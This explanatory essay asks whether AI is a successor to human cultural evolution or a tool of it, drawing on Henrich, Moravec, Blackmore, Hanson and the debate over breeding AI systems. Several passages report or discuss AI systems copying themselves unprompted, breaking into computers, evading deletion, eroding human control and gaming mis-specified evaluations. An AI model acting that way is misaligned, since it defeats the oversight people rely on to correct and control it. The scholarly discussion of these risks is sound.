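# Is AI a successor to human cultural evolution or a tool of human culture?

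## What do cultural evolution, successor and tool mean here?

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another. A cook learns a recipe from a parent and alters it, and a neighbour copies the altered version. Boat designs, marriage rules and ways of proving theorems change in much the same way. Since the 1980s biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have studied the process with mathematical models, and later with experiments. AI models raise a new question for the field because they learn from very large collections of human writing and pass parts of them on to other people. Some thinkers expect AI to succeed humanity as the bearer of culture, while others regard it as a tool of a culture that remains human. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things.

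### Culture and how it evolves

Culture is information, such as skills, beliefs and norms, that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or record, and that affects how they act. Definitions differ on who the "others" can be. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition, which restricts culture to what individuals acquire "from other members of their species". *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how AI affects cultural evolution, uses "from other individuals" instead. Under the older wording, what a student learns from a chatbot is culture only if the chatbot counts as a channel for human authors, while the newer wording allows the chatbot itself to be the teacher. The choice of definition can therefore decide part of the dispute without any evidence about AI.

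Cultural transmission is the passing of culture from one learner to another. Mesoudi (2024) points out in *Cultural Evolution* that genes come only from parents, while culture also comes from teachers, friends, books and the internet. When choosing whom to copy, people favour the prestigious or follow the majority. Variation means that competing forms of a skill or belief, called cultural variants, exist side by side. Selection makes some variants more common because people prefer to adopt them. Variants can also become more or less common by chance, as first names seem to. Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the main processes with European history between 1300 and 1600, when Chinese gunpowder added a variant, Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideals changed selection.

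Paper aeroplanes show all of this on a small scale. Suppose the first person to fold one has nothing to copy and makes a plain dart that flies two metres. A second person copies the dart but doubles the fold at the nose, and the plane flies three metres. A third copies carelessly, and the plane drops at once. A fourth, who has seen how far each plane flew, copies the second. The extra fold survives and the third person's mistake disappears, although the fourth person may have no idea why a heavier nose helps.

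In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) had ten chains of ten people build paper planes. Each participant had five minutes to watch earlier members of the chain and five minutes to build, and the finished planes stayed on display with their flight distances written beside them. The builders' best flights averaged 226.5 cm for the first person in a chain and 714.6 cm for the tenth. Planes from the same chain also looked more alike than planes from different chains, so small traditions had formed.

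Cumulative culture is culture that improves over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) propose a weaker minimum, in which somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. The paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) meet that minimum but probably not the stricter definition. Flights lengthened by 1.21 m over eight "generations" in which each builder saw one predecessor's plane, but by slightly more, 1.38 m, when people built eight planes in a row on their own.

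Homing pigeons also meet the minimal definition, so it doesn't require a human mind. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair with a naive one. The later pairs ended up flying shorter routes than birds whose companions stayed the same. According to *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025), improvement with no fixed limit seems to be unique to humans. In this process, new tools create new problems, which call for further tools. Such growth was extremely rare in the paper's simulations.

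### The collective brain

Many researchers credit the success of the human species more to shared learning than to individual intelligence. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human cleverness comes mainly from sharing information across communities and generations, and only secondarily from the power of single brains. They call the resulting network a collective brain. In the earlier *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a person in a society to a neuron in a brain and attribute inventions to the network.

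Muthukrishna and Henrich base part of their case on explorers who had ordinary human brains but died in places where local people lived well, because they lacked the local know-how. They also point to how inventions happen. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, and both Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. When the ideas behind an invention are already circulating, several people are likely to combine them at about the same time. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute most innovation to lucky accidents, recombination of existing ideas and small improvements, though they admit that they rely on well-known cases because nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions.

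Culture also includes practices that work without anyone understanding them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long leaching and toasting make it edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which takes the example from Henrich, notes that doses too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped the tedious steps would therefore notice nothing wrong for a long time. The paper uses this point to show that some customs must withstand individual reasoning.

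Individual thought also matters. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts. They found that human reasoning contributed a good deal to innovation, even though groups made more complex things than any isolated person could in the same time. Mesoudi reports no consensus on which mental, social and demographic factors make human culture cumulative. There is good evidence that shared learning matters a great deal, but how much of the credit it deserves is still an open question.

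### How many learners does a skill need?

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a formula for how the number of learners affects a skill, such as making nets. His model has N learners, each with some level of the skill. In every generation, all of them try to copy the best performer, and most fall short. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The peak of the curve is a distance α below the skill level of the person they copied, so α is the typical loss in copying. The width of the curve is set by β, which measures how much the learners' results vary.

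Two gaps then decide what happens to average skill. The best of N learners stands above the average by about β ln N, since a larger group is more likely to contain somebody far out in the tail. Those who copy this person land below that level, on average by α − 0.577β; the 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the mean above the peak. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

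average change per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if this is positive, that is, if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 5 the threshold is about 83 learners. For a harder one with α/β = 7 it is about 615. Putting a few group sizes into the formula shows how the same group can fare differently with different skills:

| Learners (N) | Change per generation, α/β = 5 | Change per generation, α/β = 7 |
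|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.51β | −2.51β |
| 200 | +0.88β | −1.12β |
| 1,000 | +2.48β | +0.48β |

A group of 200 gets better at the easier skill while it loses the harder one.

β helps because uneven results include many bad nets but also the occasional excellent one, which everybody copies next time. Perfect copying would make α and β both zero, so the change would be zero too, and the nets would never improve. People can duplicate software exactly, so a machine culture needs some source of variation other than copying errors if it is to improve.

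Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost tools and skills after rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and Europeans later found that Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich estimated the pool of learners at roughly 800 and suggested that it had become too small to maintain the harder skills.

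Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the result depends on everyone copying the best performer. They say that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where people learn only from their parents. They add that six of the eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes found that it had no effect.

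Henrich had partly anticipated the point about parents. If learners sometimes copy the best performer and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The argument depends mainly on whether learners who look beyond the family can identify the best person to copy. Fay and colleagues made that difficult by requiring participants to look at every plane from the previous generation, and those who saw two or four planes made no measurable progress. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, brings together other laboratory studies that did find more accumulation in larger or partly connected groups. Having more people probably helps when they can find good examples and copy them well, but the Tasmanian case is weak evidence for any stronger claim.

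### Successor and tool

AI affects every part of this process. Image generators add variants, chatbots transmit what people have written, and recommender systems, which choose what a website's user sees next, influence selection. Mesoudi asks whether AI might be a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution. Calling AI a "successor" can mean at least three things.

A carrier keeps human culture going. In the full sense, it would keep a language or a craft in use after the last human practitioner had died. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes recommender systems and generative models as already part of the environment in which people learn from one another. This falls short of succession because people are still doing the learning.

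An independent line is a culture that evolves by itself, as machines produce variants, learn them from one another and select among them. It might begin with human material and later keep none of it. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility of a mixed case, in which selection comes to act on pairs of a human and an AI, under pressures that people find harder and harder to understand.

An heir is a successor that ought to take over, so calling AI an heir is a value judgement. AI successionism accepts that judgement and holds that AI should succeed humanity, even if humanity then loses control or dies out. However much human culture an AI carries, and however independent it is, it takes a further argument to show that it ought to take over.

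A tool is something a person or group uses for their own ends. It can be powerful, biased or harmful, and it need not serve everyone it affects. A recommender system, for example, may work very well for the company that runs it and badly for the people who see its suggestions.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises the cultural technology view, which holds that large models are more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than like intelligent agents. *Memetic Capture* (2026), by contrast, argues that earlier technologies shaped human participation in culture without replacing it, whereas AI systems can themselves act as agents that produce, select and transmit culture.

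Something can be both a tool and a successor. A book, for example, is a tool that also carries culture from the dead to the living. The two roles conflict most when the successor is an independent line of cultural evolution, because human purposes then no longer guide what gets copied. Even this difference is one of degree, and a system could move from one role to the other over time.

### Could, will and should

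People who argue about succession often conflate the claims that machines could, will and should take over cultural evolution. The first is a claim about ability, and experiments can test parts of it. The second is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on ability, costs, laws, competition and whether people try to stop it. The third is a moral claim, which no forecast can establish.

The electric car is a useful case, although Henrich and Muthukrishna discuss it for another purpose. Over a third of the cars built in American factories in 1900 were electric. After 1908, Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, and they largely disappeared from American roads for a century. Electric cars could have taken over but did not, and Henrich and Muthukrishna regard this as a society getting stuck on a solution that was worse in the long run.

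Separating the three claims makes it easier to see where people disagree. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to carry on cultural evolution without people, and looked forward to it. *Memetic Capture* also treats it as a real possibility that people will be displaced from cultural evolution, but proposes policies to prevent this.

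## How could machines take over cultural evolution from people?

Moravec's expectation that machines will carry on culture without people draws on an idea about the origin of life. In *Genetic Takeover* (1982), the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things on Earth to pass on patterns were clay crystals. A growing crystal can repeat the irregularities of the layer beneath it, and irregularities that help clay grow or spread become more common. In his account, some clays promoted the formation of organic molecules, which at first only helped the clay grow or spread. These molecules eventually included ancestors of RNA and DNA. Once those ancestors could copy themselves without the clay, life no longer needed it. *Memetic Takeover*, an essay that extends the idea to culture, adds that Cairns-Smith thought the planet had seen several such takeovers.

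The clay stage remains a conjecture, and many researchers prefer an account that starts with RNA. Moravec needs only the general pattern, in which one carrier of heredity helps to build another and then becomes dispensable. RNA and DNA may illustrate it better than clay does. On a widely held view, RNA stored hereditary information before DNA existed, and DNA later took over the storage. Every living cell still makes RNA and depends on it, so an older carrier can lose its main role without disappearing.

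### Moravec's argument

Moravec took the idea to a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in *Human Culture* (1987), a paper with the subtitle "A Genetic Takeover Underway". In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec developed it into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The job of carrying inherited information can pass from one carrier to another that the first helped to build.
2. People already inherit a great deal outside their genes, through other people's brains, libraries and computers.
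3. Machines, which are themselves products of this culture, do a larger share of the work of maintaining and extending it every year.
4. Sooner or later, machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
5. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people.

The conclusion is that culture could do without people. Moravec also writes of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which is a much stronger claim. It requires a further premise, either that machines compete with people for something both need or that people will stop taking part. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* offers a premise of the first kind: AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so machines that copy themselves efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people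 need to survive. This is plausible if machines multiply freely, but it is less clear why it would hold if people control their numbers.

The premise about inheritance outside the genes has the best support. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture, partly because culture can adapt faster. According to Nautilus's summary of their reasoning, genetic change takes decades to centuries, while cultural change can take days or years.

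Some theorists, however, doubt that culture can ever escape the control of genes. On Memetics' *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* discusses a paper that makes this case with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. Genes build the brains that copy culture, so genetic selection will favour people who resist customs that leave them with fewer children. This is a reasonable point about human culture, but the restraint works through human brains, so it would not apply to culture that machines copied from one another.

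### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore made a similar forecast based on the concept of a replicator, which is anything that leaves copies of itself, with variations that affect how many more copies are made. In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) argues that each replicator helps to build the machinery that copies the next one. Genes, the standard example of a replicator, built human bodies. When our ancestors began to imitate one another, those bodies became copying machinery for a second replicator, the meme, which is Richard Dawkins's term for whatever people copy by imitation, from songs to financial systems. People then built computers to store and send their memes. Blackmore thinks that computers are now becoming the copying machinery for a third replicator, digital information that she first called "temes" and later "tremes".

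Blackmore's test for a third replicator is that machines must do the copying, varying and selecting. A holiday photograph on a million phones fails the test because a person took it and people chose to pass it on. When the roboticist Alan Winfield objected that most of the internet was ordinary human culture in digital form, Blackmore agreed, and guessed that the amount of information meeting her test was "tiny but growing". Her candidates were search engines, automatically generated spam sites and computer viruses that their makers had abandoned. Winfield offered another candidate, a group of robots in Bristol that could run for about an hour and a half on their batteries, imitating one another's movements imperfectly and choosing which ones to repeat.

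In *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* (2008), Blackmore said the world was "on the verge" of having machines that do all three jobs. By *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI* (2018), she believed that the third replicator was already emerging. She gave no measurement to support either statement, though in 2010 she had asked whether anyone could find out how much storage such information takes up.

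Blackmore's test is easier to pass than Moravec's because it covers only what happens to information, whereas Moravec also requires machines to reproduce physically. A computer virus that mutates and spreads by itself could pass her test even if people supplied all its electricity. She accepts this dependence, and writes that people are still needed, "not least to run the power stations". In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist describes a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The biologist is stricter than Blackmore, and replies that this cannot happen until computers replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. In a comment on Blackmore's essay, William Benzon pointed to a design that would qualify, a self-replicating factory on the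 Moon that NASA described in a 1980 proposal but that nobody has built.

### How far has it gone by late 2026?

The best public figures come from Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. When it registered to sell shares, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) adds that in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But in August, Anthropic thought that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Most of the new code must therefore not have addressed whatever limits the speed of research.

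Claude also led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, by a measure of whole tasks introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task gets done, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation.

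METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the assessment settles little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The direction of change is clear enough, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

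Even "under human supervision", machines do most of the sorting that determines what human reviewers see. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. An automatic system screened every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. IT之家 adds that a second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Engineers provide further oversight, since they see the results of the tasks they set.

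Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The division is shifting, however. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

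Human culture enters large models through their training data, most of which people made. But developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, and have models grade one another's answers. 金融界 reports that Claude now helps process training data and evaluate models. Part of what a new model inherits therefore comes from older models, although people still decide which sources to use and what the graders should reward.

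People also mostly decide which models survive, though machines run many of the tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the new versions take tests of programming skill. The versions that do well become the parents of further versions. Machines copy and vary the code, and a program applies the selection rule, but Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people set the tests.

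At AI companies, executives decide which models to train, release and retire. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share-offering document as giving the founders control more or less indefinitely. It also interprets the document as showing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. So a few identifiable people could stop the process, but competition gives them a strong reason not to.

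Machines have hardly begun to take over the production of chips and energy. Software helps to design chips and run factories, but people still own, build and maintain the mines, chip plants and power stations. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, money that pays for a supply chain full of human workers. If those workers all stopped work, the 30,000 agents would soon stop running.

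Machines are far from taking over by Moravec's standard, but by Blackmore's they already do so for limited periods. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts how roughly 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising ones. In about 88 hours they had a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations break down in finite time, and they spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check. Machines did the copying, varying and selecting during those hours, but the problem was a famous one that people had chosen.

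### Do ideas replicate?

Blackmore's version assumes that culture consists of replicators, and many students of culture disagree. She quotes Richerson and Boyd, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, as asserting that "cultural variants are not replicators". The philosopher John Wilkins was enthusiastic about memes in his first papers on them, but lost faith in the idea while thinking about how culture evolves. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, he dismisses much of Blackmore's case as "handwaving". Blackmore credits him with a list of the standard objections, including that ideas have no clear boundaries and form no lines of descent. She replies that this is true of some ideas but not others.

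That reply is fair for chain letters and perhaps for tunes, but it leaves out much of culture. It's hard to say, for example, where one marriage custom ends and the next begins. Moravec's argument is hardly weaker if Wilkins is right, though, because it requires only that culture is passed down in some form. In Henrich's model of skill, most learners copy badly and the skill can still improve, so evolution can work with a rough resemblance between teacher and learner.

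In a subtler objection, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. Someone who retells a joke, for example, rarely repeats it word for word. They grasp the point and make up a new telling, using what they already know about jokes and the world. If the joke stays much the same as it spreads, that is partly because similar minds reconstruct it in similar ways, and not only because people copy it.

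This objection seems to apply to AI too, even though a computer can duplicate a model exactly. Duplicating a model transmits culture only in the sense that a photocopier does. When a new model learns from text that an older one wrote, it picks up patterns and produces sentences of its own, which looks a lot like reconstruction. If human minds help keep human culture stable, then machines with different tendencies would pull it in other directions, even if they started from the same library. Moravec writes as if "our culture" would simply continue in better hardware, but on Sperber's view, replacing the learners would probably change what they pass on. Experiments with groups of AI agents can test this to some extent.

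### Natural selection or breeding?

The kind of evolution the machines undergo also matters. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI because developers compete. He concludes that future AI agents will tend to be selfish and erode human control. An agent is selfish in this sense if it tends to behave in ways that favour its own spread, even without malice.

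Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this argument treats two kinds of selection as one. Wolves evolved under blind selection, in which whatever survived and reproduced became more common, while dogs evolved under breeders who chose which animals had puppies to get the traits they wanted. Both processes meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but the more that far-sighted agents steer the outcome, the less reason there is to expect selfishness. AI companies, regulators and customers want systems that help and obey. Boudry and Friederich call the present situation domestication, but accept that AI would become dangerous if it went feral and reproduced without supervision.

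The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between what they call "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in open environments. They are less reassured by breeding. Farmers select cattle for milk and dogs for coats, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which has always been the breeder's main advantage over animals.

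Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which programmers have selected for skill for decades. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and have become no harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do many things its developers did not plan. Boudry has a stronger answer to the objection that open AI models have thousands of users who each select for something different. Medieval farmers did not coordinate their breeding either, and still produced domestic crops. A criminal who selects an AI for fraud is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims.

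In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, and that no amount of testing can rule out a rare but catastrophic failure. They also wrote that some AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broken into other computers to do so. They say this did not result from evolution but could lead to an ecosystem. If such copies got loose, any imperfect attempt to delete them would favour those best at evading deletion, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this much, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

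Lo and Zhao show with some simple mathematics why breeding can go wrong without any escape. Individuals in their model choose between two actions. The first pays off in a proportion p of generations and the second in the rest, and anyone who picks the wrong one leaves no offspring. If a fraction f of a lineage picks the first action, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. One that stakes everything on a single action dies out as soon as the other pays off. The growth that a lineage loses per generation, measured in logarithms, is

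R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 but the lineage still splits evenly, with f = 0.5, then R is about 0.19, so in a typical generation the lineage grows about 18% less than a perfectly adapted one would. Raising f to 0.65, which halves its distance from the best value, cuts R by almost three-quarters, to about 0.05.

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution. Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as better lineages outgrow worse ones. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, keep the best one and decide how many to try. When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three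 and Darwinian evolution the slowest. Human culture already allows learning to be inherited, as in Lamarckian evolution. AI systems that rewrite their own code come closer to agent-directed evolution, so they could in principle evolve faster than human culture.

Even an obedient AI with a careful breeder can evolve in ways the breeder didn't intend if its variants are evaluated wrongly. If agents judge their variants against a target of 0.5 when the value actually rewarded is 0.8, they converge on 0.5 and keep losing 0.19 per generation while their measured scores improve. Testing more variants makes them reach the wrong target sooner. Selection by real outcomes may eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

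The dispute about breeding is mainly about danger, so it only partly settles whether machines could take over. Even perfectly tame machines could take over cultural evolution if people kept delegating work to them, including the choice of the next generation of machines. Claude models already do some of the breeder's job when one rates how much of the research other Claude models lead. Domestication is still the better description as long as people can take that job back. None of this settles whether a takeover by tame machines would be good.

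### A merger instead of a takeover

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raise a different possibility, which they treat as speculative. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they ask whether the growing dependence between people and AI could turn the two into a single unit on which selection acts. They compare this to the origin of the complex cell. More than a billion years ago, one microbe came to live inside another, and the pair became the ancestor of every animal, plant and fungus. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. In a human–AI merger, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as a hub for information, according to a summary from the German science news service idw.

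Blackmore had used the same example fifteen years earlier, in the discussion under her essay, but she compared people to the mitochondria. She thought that we might be absorbed into a larger system and end up as "little more than the energy providers". The biology allows either reading, because a merger preserves both partners but can leave one of them with very little control. idw quotes the observation that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy".

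Two organisms can become one evolutionary individual only if they reproduce together. Mitochondria pass from mother to child in the egg, so a mitochondrion that harms its host also harms its own chances of being passed on. Rainey described an equivalent for AI in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, in which children would inherit copies of their parents' AI. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, gives the general condition that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation in a way that lets selection act on the combination.

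Present-day AI is a long way from this. Millions of people share the same few models, companies replace the models every few months, and children do not inherit their parents' chatbot. A family that used AI unusually well might prosper, but its success would not spread its particular AI. Assistants that kept a lifelong memory and passed from parent to child would change that, and they seem technically possible. Even so, Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI combination could have properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation before it counted as one thinker.

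The merger may be more likely to start with whole societies than with families. In a blog post on Rainey and Hochberg's article, Bownds (2025) reads it as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between pairings of a culture and its AI. Countries and companies already differ in which models they use and how much they rely on them, and they copy rivals that do well. Selection could act on such pairings without anyone inheriting an AI from a parent.

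## Are AI systems our descendants because they inherit our culture?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AI can join the human line of descent by learning from people, without merging with them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 Quillette article whose title borrows Moravec's phrase, he argued that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He explained what he means by "descendants" in a later blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*.

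### Hanson's argument

Taken together, the two essays give an argument with five premises and two conclusions:

1. A descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it, with a similar tendency to cause more such things.
2. People now inherit most of what shapes their behaviour through culture.
3. AIs are absorbing that culture, and will pass much of it on to the AIs they help to build.
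4. Therefore AIs are our descendants.
5. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones.
6. Human-level AIs do not exist yet, so they cannot be rivals of that kind.
7. Therefore people who fight future AIs for being strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson's definition of a descendant is extremely broad. It includes anything that persists, so a person today is technically a descendant of the same person yesterday. It also includes people who pick up someone else's habits, and even pebbles. A kicked pebble may knock others in the same direction, which makes them descendants of the kicker, though not very valuable ones, because they share few features with the kicker and soon stop. An avalanche lasts longer but also ends. A computer virus that could alter its copies might have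 a longer line of descendants than one that could only duplicate itself.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) also uses the word "descendants" in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, where he applies it to AIs designed by earlier AIs. In Hanson's account, the line of descent begins with people.

The premise about human inheritance is hard to check because nobody has a common unit for measuring genes against culture. Hanson dates the dominance of culture to at least the last ten thousand years in one essay and to many hundreds of thousands of years in the other, but the date matters little to the argument. Culture plainly accounts for much of what people do, and the argument would still hold if the premise said "much" instead of "most".

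It matters more whether AIs will keep what they inherit. Hanson expects people to give AIs features such as laughter, love, law and democracy, and expects those AIs to build the same features into the next ones. But Harris points out that DNA mutations are random and roughly reversible, whereas AIs will design their descendants in a strongly directed way. A designer could keep humor and remove loyalty in a single step. Small losses would also add up. If each generation of AIs kept 95% of the human features of the one before, only 36% would be left after twenty generations. Developers currently renew the inheritance by training each new model on human writing, and these losses need not build up if they continue to do so.

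### A daughter, a pupil, a novel and an AI model

Almost anything can be a descendant, so Hanson has to say which ones deserve help. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more features from us, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread in a broad range of circumstances.

A hypothetical violin teacher has a daughter, trains a pupil and publishes a novel that a company later uses to train an AI model. Hanson discusses novels and AIs, but the ratings below are only a rough attempt to apply his criteria to her case.

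| | Features inherited from her | Need for her support | Harm to her other descendants | Prospects of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | About half her genetic variants, plus language and habits | Very high for years | Usually little | Good but slow |
| Pupil | Technique and musical taste | Moderate for a few years | Little, beyond competition for work | Good if the pupil also teaches |
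| Novel | Some ideas and a way of writing | High until publication | Almost none | Poor without human readers |
| AI model | A trace of her writing among everyone else's | Almost none | Disputed, possibly very great | Potentially enormous |

The trace is small. If her novel has 100,000 words and the company trained the model on ten trillion, she supplied one part in 100 million of the text. That is about the average share of a person's DNA that reaches a descendant 27 generations later through a single family line. Such a small contribution doesn't rule out descent, but few people feel like parents to someone who will be born in seven hundred years. The fraction also understates how much the model resembles her, because she shares most of her language and ideas with the other authors.

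It makes more sense to call the model a descendant of humanity, which is mostly what Hanson means by "our". The model inherits a great deal from humanity and depends heavily on people, who supply its chips, electricity and engineers. The improvements that let AIs spread more easily, though, will also reduce their need for human help. Hanson doesn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other.

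Hanson's critics can accept his whole vocabulary and still disagree with him over the criterion about harm. Human children are descendants too, and an AI that killed them would fail this criterion badly, however much human culture it had absorbed. Hanson concludes that advanced AIs will probably be "extra worthy descendants", but the reasons he gives in that essay are nearly all about what they inherit. AIs that reproduced without human supervision could spread in the widest range of circumstances, and Boudry and Friederich consider such AIs a grave danger.

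Hanson addresses harm elsewhere, where he points out that industrial societies are not exterminating traditional farmers and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. But foragers lost most of the good land, and many survivors lived in places that farmers could not easily use. Somebody who cares about their human grandchildren would want them to have better odds than the foragers had.

### Does the word carry the concern?

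Chemists correctly call potassium cyanide a salt, but it is poisonous, so what people know about table salt doesn't transfer to everything the term covers. Readers raised a similar objection to the word "descendant" in the comments on Hanson's post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. One objected that in biology the word means offspring and their offspring. Another thought that people seldom value descendants merely for being descendants, and are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. Hanson's answer, given in the post itself, is that descent through DNA is just a special case of a more general Darwinian theory.

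Hanson is entitled to his general theory, but his definition of descendants includes AIs only by being broad enough to include pebbles, and nobody has an instinct to look after pebbles. There is good evidence that evolved creatures indulge their offspring. To extend this claim to AIs, Hanson would need evidence that they feel the same concern for anything that inherits their culture.

People clearly care about more than their genetic relatives. Adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestry, teachers make sacrifices for their pupils, and people have died for religions whose future members they would never meet. In most of these cases, however, they care about other people, who can be happy or miserable and can love someone back.

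Whether AIs can feel is disputed. Pope Leo XIV wrote in a 2026 encyclical that AIs "do not feel joy or pain" and "do not mature through relationships" (quoted in Ford, 2026, *What should AI be to us?*). Ford also describes research suggesting that language models may have something like conscious and unconscious thoughts, in the limited sense that they can access and use some of their thoughts, but this is not evidence that they feel anything. If AIs could suffer, people would have a strong reason to care about them, but they would have the same reason to care about a suffering creature from another planet, so the AIs' descent from humans would add little to it.

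### Two lines of inheritance

Hanson defines "genes" as whatever parts of a person code for behaviour, which includes both DNA and culture. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, makes a different objection to this view. It argues that a human being has many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, so it makes no sense to call something a descendant without saying in which line. AIs may inherit human culture, but they don't inherit human DNA unless somebody preserves it. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also make the gut bacteria people excrete their descendants.

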